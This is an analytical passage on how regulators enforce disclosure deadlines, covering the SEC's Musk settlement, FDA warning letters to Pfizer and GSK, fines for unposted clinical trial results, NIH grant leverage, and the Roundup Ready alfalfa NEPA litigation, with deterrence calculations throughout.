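The SEC defended the penalty as the largest for this type of violation. It also cited the risk of losing and the cost of appeals, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’*. Sooknanan replied that the comparison with earlier penalties "obscures the whole story", because those cases did not involve a $150 million saving. But she approved the settlement on 8 July. She considered her role limited to checking that it met minimum standards of fairness and reasonableness, Stempel reported in *US judge approves Elon Musk settlement with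 SEC despite misgivings, 'red flags'*.

The $1.5 million penalty is 1% of the alleged $150 million saving. At an interest rate of 4%, $150 million earns $1.5 million in three months, and Musk had the use of the money for more than four years. In the deterrence condition, G is $150 million and F is $1.5 million, so delay would be profitable even if every late filer were certain to be fined. On the lower estimate of $74 million, the penalty is about 2% of the saving.

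The statute allowed a much larger payment. Musk's lawyers put the maximum penalty for an unintentional violation at $11,823, but the law sets the limit at a fixed amount or the defendant's gain, whichever is greater. If a court had accepted the SEC's estimate of Musk's gain, it could have ordered $150 million in disgorgement and a penalty of up to $150 million. The $300 million total would deter a buyer in Musk's position if the chance of having to pay it were above 50%. The remedy was weak because the SEC chose to pursue less than the law allowed, and a company or investor planning to file late has to guess years ahead what the SEC will pursue.

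### The sweep of September 2024

Four months before suing Musk, the SEC announced charges against 23 people and entities for reporting their holdings and trades late. Musk's lawyers used these cases to argue that he was being singled out. None of the 23 had to give up a profit. By the lawyers' account, individuals paid between $10,000 and $200,000 and entities between $40,000 and $750,000.

One of the entities, the investment firm Essex Woodlands, filed its first report 19 days after crossing 5%, about nine days late under the ten-day rule, and paid $225,000. One individual whose reports were months late paid $10,000. These amounts are hard to compare because SEC orders often cover several filings, but they don't seem to increase with the length of the delay.

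Sweeps raise p because they let the SEC settle many small cases at once. A fine of $50,000 is probably enough for a shareholder who forgot to file, but it is far too small for someone who is buying a company, whose gain from filing late depends on how many shares are still for sale at the old price.

### Consequences that need no lawsuit

Listed companies must also publish their own annual and quarterly reports. If these are late, some consequences follow without anybody going to court.

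The fastest remedy is the loss of Form S-3, a short registration statement that lets a company prepare an offering in advance and sell new shares within a day or so when the price is good. The standard long form can take weeks of drafting and SEC review. Under the rules in force in 2025, a company could use Form S-3 only if it had filed its reports on time for the previous twelve calendar months. A company that needed longer could file a notice and get 15 extra days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one. If it missed the extended deadline by three days in mid-March, for example, it could not use Form S-3 until 1 April of the following year.

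Stock exchanges can also delist companies that file late. The New York Stock Exchange gives a company six months to file and can allow up to six more before it starts delisting. Nasdaq asks for a plan within 60 days and can allow up to 180 days from the original due date. These periods are long, but the company must publicly announce the exchange's notice, so investors learn of the problem well before any delisting.

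The SEC can also revoke the registration of a company's shares after an agency hearing, and brokers may then no longer trade them. Revocation punishes the shareholders whom the reports were meant to inform. The SEC mostly uses it against dormant companies that have filed nothing for years, and rarely against companies that file late.

Of these, the loss of Form S-3 eligibility is the most useful model for a disclosure deadline. No official has to investigate or decide anything, so the probability of the penalty (p) is close to 1 and the company has nobody to negotiate with. A certain loss of $1 million deters as much as a $3.3 million fine that has the 30% chance of enforcement used earlier. The loss also starts at once, whereas Musk's penalty took more than four years.

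However, a company with no plans to raise money loses little from this penalty. The penalty can also last the same twelve months whether a report is three days or three months late, so the exchange's deadline is the main reason to hurry.

Musk faced none of this, because these rules apply to companies, not their shareholders. In Germany, a shareholder who fails to report a large holding on time, as Musk did, automatically loses the voting rights on the shares until the report is filed, and for six more months if the failure was deliberate or grossly negligent. Losing those rights is a more serious threat than a $1.5 million fine to an investor who is buying shares to gain control of a company.

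## FDA warning letters and the penalties behind them

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can publish a company's violations on its own, but it generally needs the Justice Department and a court to punish them. In 2010 it sent a warning letter to Pfizer, which had filed thousands of side-effect reports late. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) paid a $243 million criminal fine for omitting safety data on one drug from its reports to the agency.

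### The steps from inspection to prosecution

| Step | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | Investigators give the company a list of problems on a document called Form 483 | FDA |
| Untitled letter | The FDA describes violations that it considers less serious | FDA |
| Warning letter | The FDA publishes significant violations and asks for a reply, usually within 15 working days | FDA |
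| Seizure | A US Marshal takes the goods | Justice Department and a federal court |
| Injunction or consent decree | A judge orders the company to stop, or to fix the problem | Justice Department and a federal court |
| Prosecution | The company, its managers or both face criminal charges | Justice Department and a federal court |

The FDA doesn't have to take these steps in order. Its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) lets staff go straight to enforcement if a violation is flagrant, repeated or reasonably likely to injure someone. A warning letter is "informal and advisory" and doesn't commit the FDA to further action, so the agency holds that a company can't sue over it. But the letter puts the company on notice, which helps the government if it later goes to court. Staff address it to the most senior person they can identify.

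In a seizure case, the goods are formally the defendant. The chapter on court actions in the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* advises staff to leave goods worth less than $2,000 to state or local officials where possible, unless the goods are a health hazard. Seizure works better against contaminated or unapproved products than against late paperwork, because a drug usually remains legal to sell when its maker is late with a report.

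An injunction can order a company to change its conduct. Often the company and the government negotiate the terms and a judge approves them, and the injunction is then called a consent decree. In 2002 the drug maker Schering-Plough agreed to a decree that required it to pay $500 million, and more if it missed the deadlines for fixing its factories.

Prosecutors can charge managers who did nothing dishonest. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. His authority to prevent or correct the violation was enough to convict him. A first offence of this kind is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. The offence is a felony if the person intended to defraud or has a previous conviction.

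The FDA cannot seek a moderate fine when a drug company reports side effects late, because Congress has authorized civil penalties only for some other breaches, such as failing to submit trial results. The agency can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to make the required reports, but that would also take the drug away from patients who need it.

The FDA has more power over companies that need something from it. It can withhold approval of new drugs made at a factory with unresolved violations and turn away imports at the border. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* reports a letter to a Brazilian company that had not answered a written request for records. A foreign company in that position can lose its American customers without a judge's involvement.

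### Pfizer's late side-effect reports

A drug company must report any serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. Serious effects include death, a hospital stay and lasting disability. An effect is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it.

The deadline therefore depends on a date that the company knows and the FDA doesn't. A late report normally gives the date the company received the information, so the FDA can work out the delay. If the company never files a report, the FDA has no such date, and an inspector has to find the omission in the company's files.

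FDA investigators found both problems when they inspected Pfizer's New York headquarters from 29 June to 10 August 2009, according to the FDA's warning letter to Pfizer (2010). Between March 2006 and early December 2008, Pfizer submitted 80,560 of these 15-day reports, and 3,558 of them (4%) were late. Over the next seven months, about 1,508 (9%) were late. One report about the cholesterol drug Lipitor was 1,141 days late. The FDA had extended the deadline to 30 days for the hormone drug Provera, but Pfizer missed it by 1,720 days in one case.

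Pfizer had sent some reports only after the inspectors found them. It had also failed to send 15-day reports on 11 cases of vision problems in Viagra users, including one described as "blindness", because its staff had classified the cases as non-serious or downgraded them. Pfizer accepted that four of the 11 should have gone to the FDA under the rule.

The company attributed many of the delays to a new computer system and staff errors in using it. It told the FDA that reporting had improved after May 2009 but gave no comparable figures. FDA inspectors had cited the company for similar failures in 2004 and 2006, and it had promised corrections then too. Most of the late reports look like neglect rather than strategy, but neglect less convincingly explains why the company downgraded a report of blindness.

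The FDA sent its letter on 26 May 2010, 289 days after the inspection ended. It warned Pfizer of possible prosecution or an injunction, and said it might withhold approval of pending new drug applications that named the inspected site as a supplier or manufacturer. Fox News' *FDA warns Pfizer for not reporting side effects* drew attention to the threat to approvals, but the site was a head office, so few applications can have been at risk.

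Pfizer's *Patient Safety* describes new internal systems for processing side-effect reports and a single database, introduced in late 2010, that also covered the products of Wyeth, a drug company Pfizer had bought the year before. The FDA's warning letter probably helped bring about these changes, though Pfizer would have had to merge the two companies' records anyway. Pfizer does not appear to have paid a fine over the late reports.

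Other companies, including Sanofi-Aventis and Actelion, received similar letters. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Warning Letter Shows Challenges Of Upgrading AER Systems* (2010) noted that letters about side-effect reporting were becoming more common but were still much rarer than those about manufacturing.

### GlaxoSmithKline and the missing Avandia data

GSK's diabetes drug Avandia was one of its best-selling products in the mid-2000s. Between 2001 and 2007, the company left certain safety data out of the reports it had to send the FDA. The omissions included data from studies done after the drug's approval, two of which GSK had started because European regulators were worried about heart risks.

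In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to three crimes, all misdemeanours, as Rx Compliance Report's *GSK's $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion In Scope Of Pharma Plea* (2012) notes. Only one of them concerned the Avandia reports. The headline figure of $3 billion covered much else, as the breakdown in the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* makes clear:

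| Conduct | Type of payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Avandia safety data out of reports to the FDA | Criminal fine | $243 million | 8% |
| Promoting the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin for unapproved uses | Criminal fine and forfeiture | $757 million | 25% |
| Promoting several drugs for unapproved uses and paying doctors kickbacks | Civil settlement | $1,043 million | 35% |
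| Misleading doctors about Avandia's safety | Civil settlement | $657 million | 22% |
| Reporting false drug prices | Civil settlement | $300 million | 10% |

GSK admitted the three crimes, but the civil claims remained allegations. It also signed a five-year agreement with the health department under which executives could lose bonuses for serious misconduct.

The penalty came 11 years after the first reporting failure and five years after the last. At 4% interest, a fine paid 11 years after a failure costs a company about 65% of what it would have cost if paid immediately.

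Even so, $243 million is a large fine for incomplete reports, particularly because the FDA had the data. According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012), GSK had provided it "in other forms", but not in the annual reports that the FDA uses to spot safety trends. The government also didn't have to prove that Avandia had hurt anyone. The FDA added warnings about heart failure and heart attacks to the drug's label from 2007. But in 2013 it lifted its prescribing restrictions after a new review of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack.

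Fines for this offence used to be very small. In 1985 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours for not telling the FDA about deaths and illnesses linked to its arthritis drug Oraflex. The company paid $25,000, and one of its former executives paid $15,000. The usual maximum for a company is now $200,000 per misdemeanour, or $500,000 if someone died, but a court can instead impose up to twice what the offender gained or the victims lost. A fine as large as GSK's is possible only under the limit based on gains or losses.

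Whether such a fine deters late reporting depends on how likely it is. Suppose a company saves $30 million over six years by understaffing the department that handles side-effect reports. If the possible fine is $243 million, the saving exceeds the expected fine unless the chance of prosecution is above about 12%. Pfizer and GSK broke the same section of the drug law, which requires companies to report safety data after approval, but only GSK was prosecuted. Its reporting failure came to court alongside a much larger investigation of its marketing, which included four lawsuits by whistleblowers. A company whose only fault is late reporting can reasonably expect a warning letter rather than prosecution.

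### Weight-loss drugs sold without approval

Pfizer and GSK were late with information about drugs the FDA had approved, while sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs offer products that nobody has submitted for approval. In compounding, a pharmacy prepares a drug itself, traditionally for a patient who can't take the standard version. The law exempts compounded drugs from approval under certain conditions and gives pharmacies more freedom to copy a commercial drug during a shortage.

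Shortages of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of the most popular weight-loss injections, let a large business in cheaper compounded copies develop. Much of it ran through telehealth firms, which connect patients with doctors and pharmacies online. The FDA declared both shortages over by early 2025, but many firms kept selling the copies.

On 9 September 2025 the FDA's drug center sent 66 warning letters, mostly to online pharmacies and sellers of compounded drugs. In 2026 it sent letters to more than two dozen telehealth firms for marketing compounded GLP-1 drugs without authorization, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, telehealth firms for illegally marketing GLP-1*.

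There seems to be no public count of how many of the firms warned in 2026 changed their marketing or stopped selling. Such a count would be hard to make because a firm can delete a claim from its website in minutes and restore it just as quickly. The FDA's manual therefore allows staff to leave a case open even after a seller corrects its site.

One large firm's experience suggests that more serious threats work faster. Hims & Hers received a warning letter in September 2025 about its claims for compounded semaglutide but kept selling the drug. In February 2026 it launched a compounded semaglutide pill. The FDA promised action, and the health department referred the company to the Justice Department. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill two days after the launch. Fear of a lawsuit from Novo Nordisk, which makes the approved drug, may also have contributed to the withdrawal.

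The hold on unapproved drugs, described earlier, applies to these firms too, but in practice it restrains only companies that apply for approval or depend on the FDA's goodwill. If a firm simply starts selling, the agency has to send letters or go to court.

### How often letters lead to correction

The best recent figures come from *Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025). Li and Gibbs, who work at a Washington law firm, reviewed 3,678 warning letters issued between January 2020 and September 2025 to see which had a close-out letter, which the FDA sends when it has verified that the company fixed the violations. Only 431 (11.7%) had one, after an average of 486 days. The comparable rate in 2011 was 17.8%.

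Some of the open cases were too new to have been closed. Leaving out the 2025 letters, none of which had been closed, raises the closure rate only to about 13%. Tobacco made up about a third of the sample, but even if none of the closed cases involved tobacco, the rate for the other letters would still be below 18%.

The share of companies that correct their violations is almost certainly higher than the 11.7% close-out rate. The FDA usually has to inspect a company again to verify a correction, and it has too few inspectors to check everyone promptly. It also sends no close-out letter if the company has gone out of business or the violation can't be corrected. For example, a company can fix the system that made a report 1,141 days late, but it can't undo the delay. The low rate therefore mainly shows that the FDA seldom confirms corrections, and companies know this when they decide how much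 to spend on them.

Li and Gibbs did not track how many letters led to a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution, but the FDA's annual statistics allow a rough estimate. In the late 2010s they listed fewer than 30 seizures and injunctions a year, compared with hundreds of warning letters, or many thousands counting those to tobacco shops. Some of those court cases didn't follow a letter, so the chance that a given letter led to court was probably a few percent at most. These figures don't show how many companies comply early to avoid a letter, which may be the larger effect.

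### Is a public letter enough?

Warning letters take the FDA relatively little effort because it doesn't need to persuade a prosecutor or prove its case to a judge. It can warn dozens of firms in a day, and has issued around 50 letters a month in recent years. Customers, investors and rival companies can also learn about the problem from a letter, and many recipients prefer fixing the problem to having to explain it.

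The FDA could issue and publish warning letters faster. Under its procedures, a letter should follow about 30 working days after an inspection. Li and Gibbs found an average of 124 days, and another 19 before the letter appeared online. One letter to a maker of medical tests took 355 days to appear. These delays are still much shorter than the five years between GSK's last failure and its fine. The FDA can move more quickly, as in July 2025, when it published a letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness trackers, within a day of issuing it.

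The main weakness is that a company that corrects a violation late usually pays nothing. The FDA generally doesn't send a warning letter if the company has already fixed the violations adequately. A company can therefore wait for an inspection, correct the problem while the FDA is drafting its letter, and avoid even the publicity of a warning. This works like the cure period described earlier, but has no fixed end.

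The company in the first section's example gains $100,000 for each day it launches ahead of its safety report. If the FDA inspected it on launch day and took the average time to send a warning letter, and the company used its full 15 working days to reply, it would gain about $14.5 million before it had to show any correction. The FDA might then take the company to court, but that is unlikely given the figures above.

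The FDA could reply that most companies aren't calculating in this way, and Pfizer's computer problems fit that view. A company with a broken reporting system needs instructions and a deadline more than punishment. That is a fair defence of the first letter, but a much weaker one for a company where inspectors found similar problems in 2004, 2006 and 2009. A fine of a few million dollars, which the FDA could impose without a prosecutor, would have been most useful at that point.

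## Clinical trial results that were never posted

Congress did let the FDA impose fines without going through a prosecutor for breaches of one disclosure duty. Since 2007, the sponsors of many clinical trials have had to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and the fine for not doing so can run into millions of dollars. As of July 2026, the FDA had not imposed any of these fines, although almost 30% of the trials most likely to fall under the law had no results on the site.

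### Who must post results, and when

The National Library of Medicine launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to help patients find trials of experimental drugs. Sponsors often left unfavourable results unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 therefore required a summary of results, good or bad, and detailed rules followed in 2017.

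The duty to submit results covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that have a link to the United States, such as an American trial site. It excludes Phase 1 trials, which are small early safety tests, and feasibility studies of devices. Less than 15% of the studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 were covered, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). Each covered trial has one "responsible party", usually the company or institution running it, which must submit the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the trial's main outcome.

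The law allows some delays. A company seeking approval for a new product or a new use can file a certification that postpones the results for up to two years. Any responsible party can ask for an extension for good cause, or for a waiver. The certification counts only if it arrives before the original deadline. But according to *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a report by the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the submission website for a time accepted late certifications and displayed a new due date. Some sponsors may therefore have believed they had more time.

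### When the daily fine starts

If results seem to be missing, the FDA usually begins with a pre-notice, a letter that asks the responsible party to check its records and promptly submit any missing results. The FDA reviews the trial again 30 days after the party receives the letter. If it then determines that the party broke the law, it must send a notice of noncompliance, which gives the party 30 days to correct the violation. This second period is a cure period, which some AI laws also provide.

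Published accounts of the fine differ on its amount and on when the daily charges begin. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a fine of up to $10,000 a day until the sponsor corrects the violation. *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the inflation-adjusted figure of $15,107 a day. Neither mentions a notice in describing the fine. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), from the law firm McDermott, describes a flat amount plus a daily amount that starts only 30 days after a notice.

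McDermott is right. The penalty provisions that follow the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* set a maximum of $10,000 for all violations decided in a single proceeding. The daily $10,000 comes on top, but only for days after the 30-day period that follows a notice. If a sponsor posts its results L days late, and the notice arrives n days after the deadline, the maximum fine is

$10,000 + $10,000 × max(0, L − n − 30)

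For results posted exactly a year late, this gives very different amounts depending on when the FDA acts:

| When the notice arrives | Days that count | Maximum in the statute | Maximum at $15,107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $10,000 | $15,107 |
| 335 days after the deadline | 0 | $10,000 | $15,107 |
| 180 days after the deadline | 155 | $1.56 million | $2.36 million |
| The day after the deadline | 334 | $3.35 million | $5.06 million |

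Without a notice, the maximum penalty is $15,107, or about $41 a day for a year's delay. A sponsor that never posted results for 50 trials would face the same maximum if the FDA covered all 50 in one proceeding, or about $300 per trial.

No daily fine can build up on a trial whose sponsor never received a notice, and the FDA has sent very few. This also undermines a figure that campaigners use, the $46 billion in fines that UAEM's report says the government is "due" but has failed to collect. A total that large only makes sense if every overdue day counts, with or without a notice.

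In the next paragraph of the statute, Congress set a penalty without a month-long grace period. It covers companies that, for example, fail to carry out a safety study the FDA required after approving a drug. If the violation continues after a written notice, the company owes $250,000 for the first 30 days or any part of them. The amount doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per 30-day period. The total is capped at $10 million, which a company would reach within a year.

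Even the maximum daily fine for missing trial results is small for a large drug company. If a drug sells $1 billion a year and an unfavourable result would reduce sales by 1%, not posting the result is worth about $27,000 a day in revenue, which is more than the maximum fine.

### How many results are missing

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the best-known early count in *The Lancet* in 2020, using data from September 2019. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* cites their finding that only 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due to report (41%) had done so within the year.

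The latest official figure is from the FDA (2026), which found that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the duty had no results on the site. The two figures can't be compared to show a trend, because the *Lancet* study counted both late and missing results, while the FDA counted only missing ones. But reporting seems to have improved after the 2017 rules. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, described two 2025 studies in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. One, which he co-wrote, found better reporting after 2017, especially for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The other found that large companies generally report better than academic medical centers.

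That second finding matters for choosing a remedy because it suggests that most of the gap comes from neglect. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the 2026 analysis, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, and some surely do. But if suppression were the main cause, large companies should have the worst record, because they have the most money at stake. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, report from their experience as lawyers in the field that the usual causes are staff turnover, missed dates and confusion about who is responsible. Many hospitals lack the departments that large companies have for this work.

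### Thousands of overdue trials and ten notices

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients had submitted results that had not yet passed the library's quality review. The FDA called the messages "an extra step" before it considered further action, so a sponsor could now receive three communications before the statutory 30 days began.

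The formal letters are much rarer. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. The first notice of noncompliance went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021 over a trial that ended in June 2017. Acceleron had ignored a pre-notice sent in July 2020, as Craven (2021) reports in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*. Unless Acceleron had an extension, its results were almost three years late when the notice arrived. It could still have limited its fine to the flat amount by posting them within 30 days.

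In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page still listed eight notices and showed no fines. The FDA had sent response letters in six of the eight cases, between 108 and 304 days after the notice. The recipients may have posted their results well before those letters, so the dates don't prove that anyone missed the 30-day deadline.

The FDA sent two more notices in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Duchesnay's case started with a pre-notice, the FDA's *Submission of Clinical Trial Results Information Pursuant to 42 U.S.C. 282(j)* (2026), signed on 17 March, about a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results into the submission system as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission. It seems to have left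 the form unfinished rather than deliberately hidden the results, but they stayed out of public view for years. The FDA sent the notice about seven months after the pre-notice. The 30 days the companies had to post their results ended around the end of November at the latest, and the FDA could then start counting daily fines against either company if it had still not posted.

### Why the FDA refused to promise fines

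In February 2023 UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, to follow up more strictly with notices, and to fine sponsors who still didn't comply. It also asked the agency to publish its pre-notices. The FDA (2024) agreed to publish them and refused the rest.

On fines, the FDA relied on enforcement discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which violations to pursue. It cited *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can overcome that presumption by giving the agency rules to follow.

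The 2007 act requires the FDA to send a notice once it determines that a party has broken the law, but the penalty provisions set no deadline for that determination. The fine is "not more than" a given amount, and the FDA may reduce or cancel it. A legislature that wants missed deadlines to lead to fines has to remove the agency's discretion over whether to review a case, when to decide that a party broke the law, and whether and how much to fine.

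Courts are more willing to review an agency's reading of the law. In 2016, the health department decided that sponsors need not post results for trials that took place between 2007 and 2017 and ended before the product was approved. Two researchers, Charles Seife and Peter Lurie, sued, and a federal judge ruled that the law required those results. The ruling changed what sponsors had to post, but it could not make the FDA fine those who failed to do so.

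On practical grounds, the FDA argued that fines take a lot of work to impose. It has to prove each violation, find witnesses and offer a hearing before an administrative law judge. The sponsor can appeal within the health department and then to a federal court. The FDA also has to establish that the trial falls under the duty. Staff check this by hand against confidential documents because no software can do it reliably. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker of overdue trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, but its staff can't see those documents.

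This is a good reason not to seek the flat fine, because a contested hearing could easily cost more than $15,107. It is a weaker reason for sending so few letters, because a pre-notice requires a review of the trial but no witnesses or judge. NIH had sent 317 letters about possible violations by February 2023, while the FDA had sent 92 pre-notices, according to UAEM, which attributes the difference to NIH's automated quarterly report. The FDA replied to Congress that other parts of its inspection programme might do more for public health. That may be true, and a legislature should expect any busy regulator to make the same judgment when a disclosure duty is one of many it enforces.

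### Do the letters work without fines?

People who receive a letter from the FDA usually act on it. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and colleagues obtained the agency's early pre-notices through a freedom of information request. Craven reports that 57 of them concerned missing results, and that the median time to submission was 22 days. In December 2023, Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90% of over 100 pre-notices had led recipients to resolve the problem. All five parties that had received a notice of noncompliance by then had also resolved their cases.

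These numbers probably overstate the letters' effect a little. A party can resolve a case by showing that it owed no results, and the FDA closed some cases because the responsible party no longer existed. There is also no comparison group of similar sponsors who received no letter. But sponsors who had missed a deadline, sometimes by years, would not normally all post results within a few weeks of receiving a letter by chance, so most of the effect is likely real.

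The fine may contribute to this even though the FDA has not used it. A sponsor that receives a notice knows that the FDA has identified it and reviewed its trial, and that posting the results costs far less than a fine of $15,107 a day. If every sponsor complies at this stage, the FDA never needs to fine anyone. The absence of fines in the FDA's table is therefore weak evidence that the fine is useless.

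The fine gives sponsors little reason to meet the original deadline, however. Between February 2023 and April 2026 the FDA sent 140 pre-notices, or about 44 a year. At that rate it would need almost 70 years to reach the 3,000 trials in its March messages, and at the 250 a year that UAEM wanted it would need 12 years. A sponsor that waits for a pre-notice will probably never receive one. If it does, it can post its results within the time allowed and pay nothing. By July 2026, every recipient had done so or been allowed to.

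Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, told Al-Faruque that some sponsors don't know they have to post results and others forget while working on a journal article. They suggested periodic reminders. If such neglect is the main cause of missing results, cheap reminders should achieve more than fines, and the FDA was right to send thousands at once. Sending them before the deadline would have been more useful, because a reminder a month ahead could prevent the delay and would cost no more than one sent years later.

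Publicity may help too. UAEM found in 2019 that 27 of 40 leading American universities had broken the reporting rules. By 2021 Columbia had raised its compliance from 16.7% to 100%, and Northwestern from 30% to 100%. The effect of publicity is uncertain, because UAEM was judging its own campaign and Seife and Lurie's lawsuit was under way in the same period. But a motivated university can evidently clear its backlog within two years.

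### What withholding grants has added

NIH has a stronger hold over researchers because it pays for their work. The 2007 law directs it to stop funding institutions whose researchers have not reported results, but for years it did little to carry this out. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported*, a 2022 audit by the health department's inspector general, found that of 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020, 35 reported on time, 12 reported late and 25 had not reported. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, highlighted the audit's finding that 21 of the 37 parties that had broken the rules began a new NIH-funded trial before submitting their late results.

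NIH became stricter that year. It told two of its own scientists that it would approve no more of their research until they reported their trial results, and both then did. It also began requiring outside researchers to prove that they had registered and reported their trials before they could file the annual progress report required for the next year's funding. Between July and November 2022, it brought 235 outside researchers into compliance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *NIH Toughens Enforcement of Delayed Clinical Trials Reporting*, a reprint of a *Science* article.

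NIH's later figures cover 530 trials run outside NIH, with results due between 2020 and 2022. By March 2023, 96% had reported, but only 37% had met the deadline. In the earlier audit, 65% had reported, 49% on time. That audit was small and included NIH's own laboratories, so the comparison is rough. Still, the threat to funding seems to have nearly eliminated missing results among these trials, though most results still came late. TranspariMED's *NIH crack down* also credits the new controls with nearly doubling the speed of reporting.

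The timing of the check probably explains much of this. A researcher who misses the deadline in March loses nothing until the progress report is due, perhaps in December, and can post the results the week before. NIH could reduce the lateness if its decisions on new grants took into account how many days late each trial's results were, not only whether they have been posted.

TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, wants NIH to cut off funding to whole institutions with poor records. He predicts that doing so properly once would solve 95% of the problem. That number is a guess, but penalizing institutions fits the evidence that central offices get results posted. A cutoff would also stop the work of researchers who had reported on time and interrupt trials with patients already enrolled, which is probably why NIH has preferred to pressure individuals.

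Grant rules don't apply to a company that pays for its own trials. The equivalent would be to delay approval of its next drug. Companies must already certify in a marketing application that they have met the ClinicalTrials.gov requirements, and knowingly filing a false certification is an offence. But the FDA told Congress in 2023 that missing results would not prevent it from approving a product. UAEM argues that the law requires companies to comply before approval. If the FDA agreed, a company would have to post its overdue results before it could sell the new drug, and the agency wouldn't need to prove a violation at a hearing.

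## Genetically modified alfalfa and court orders to stop

A federal agency that skips a required environmental impact statement has broken the law and is unlikely to act against itself, so someone outside the agency has to sue and ask a court to stop the project. Seed growers and environmental groups sued in 2006 over genetically modified alfalfa that farmers had already begun planting, and in 2007 they won a nationwide ban on new planting. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban went too far and that a missing study does not by itself justify an order to stop. Opponents of a detention camp in Florida had far less time to act in 2025, because the state built it in eight days.

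### Approval without an impact statement

Alfalfa is a hay crop grown mainly for cattle, and one planting lasts several years. Monsanto engineered Roundup Ready alfalfa to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller it sells as Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Nobody could plant the crop freely until the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), deregulated it. Of the NEPA cases, this one is the closest to a product release, because one approval opened the market and thousands of customers then spread the product across the country.

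APHIS deregulated the crop in June 2005. It had written an environmental assessment, a short study to help decide whether it needed a full impact statement, and concluded that it didn't. The main concern was that bees can carry alfalfa pollen for miles, and a conventional plant that receives it can produce seed with the Roundup Ready gene. Organic farmers, and growers who export to countries that reject modified crops, could then lose customers. APHIS assumed without checking that these growers could protect themselves.

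Geertson Seed Farms, a conventional alfalfa seed business, sued in February 2006 with another grower and several environmental groups. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so planting continued while the court considered the case. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Overturns Nationwide Injunction on Roundup Ready Alfalfa* (2010) reports that more than 3,000 farmers in 48 states planted about 220,000 acres in the roughly two years before the court intervened. Monsanto counted 5,500 growers and 263,000 acres, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Monsanto Wins as Court Backs Alfalfa Seed Planting* (2010). Either acreage is about 1% of the country's alfalfa land.

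### The ban and its reversal

In February 2007 Judge Charles Breyer, in San Francisco, ruled that APHIS had violated NEPA by failing to properly examine how far the gene would spread or whether heavier use of glyphosate would produce resistant weeds. In March he banned new planting from the end of the month. In May he cancelled the approval and extended the ban until APHIS had finished an impact statement.

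Under the ban, alfalfa that was already planted could stay in the ground. Forage Genetics sold the seed under licence from Monsanto. Its president, Mark McCaslin, recalled in AgWeb's *Supreme Court Overturns Roundup Ready Alfalfa Injunction* that the company also kept its contracts with growers who were already producing seed. APHIS had proposed a compromise allowing new planting at a minimum distance from conventional seed fields. Judge Breyer rejected it, partly because APHIS had not yet studied whether such limits would work.

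An appeals court upheld the ban, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to one in June 2010. Justice Stephen Breyer took no part because the trial judge, Charles Breyer, is his brother. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the judge should not have stopped APHIS from partially approving the crop before the impact statement was ready. A partial approval might have allowed planting only in regions far from the plaintiffs' farms, where it would have done them no harm. If a partial approval had threatened them, they could have sued again.

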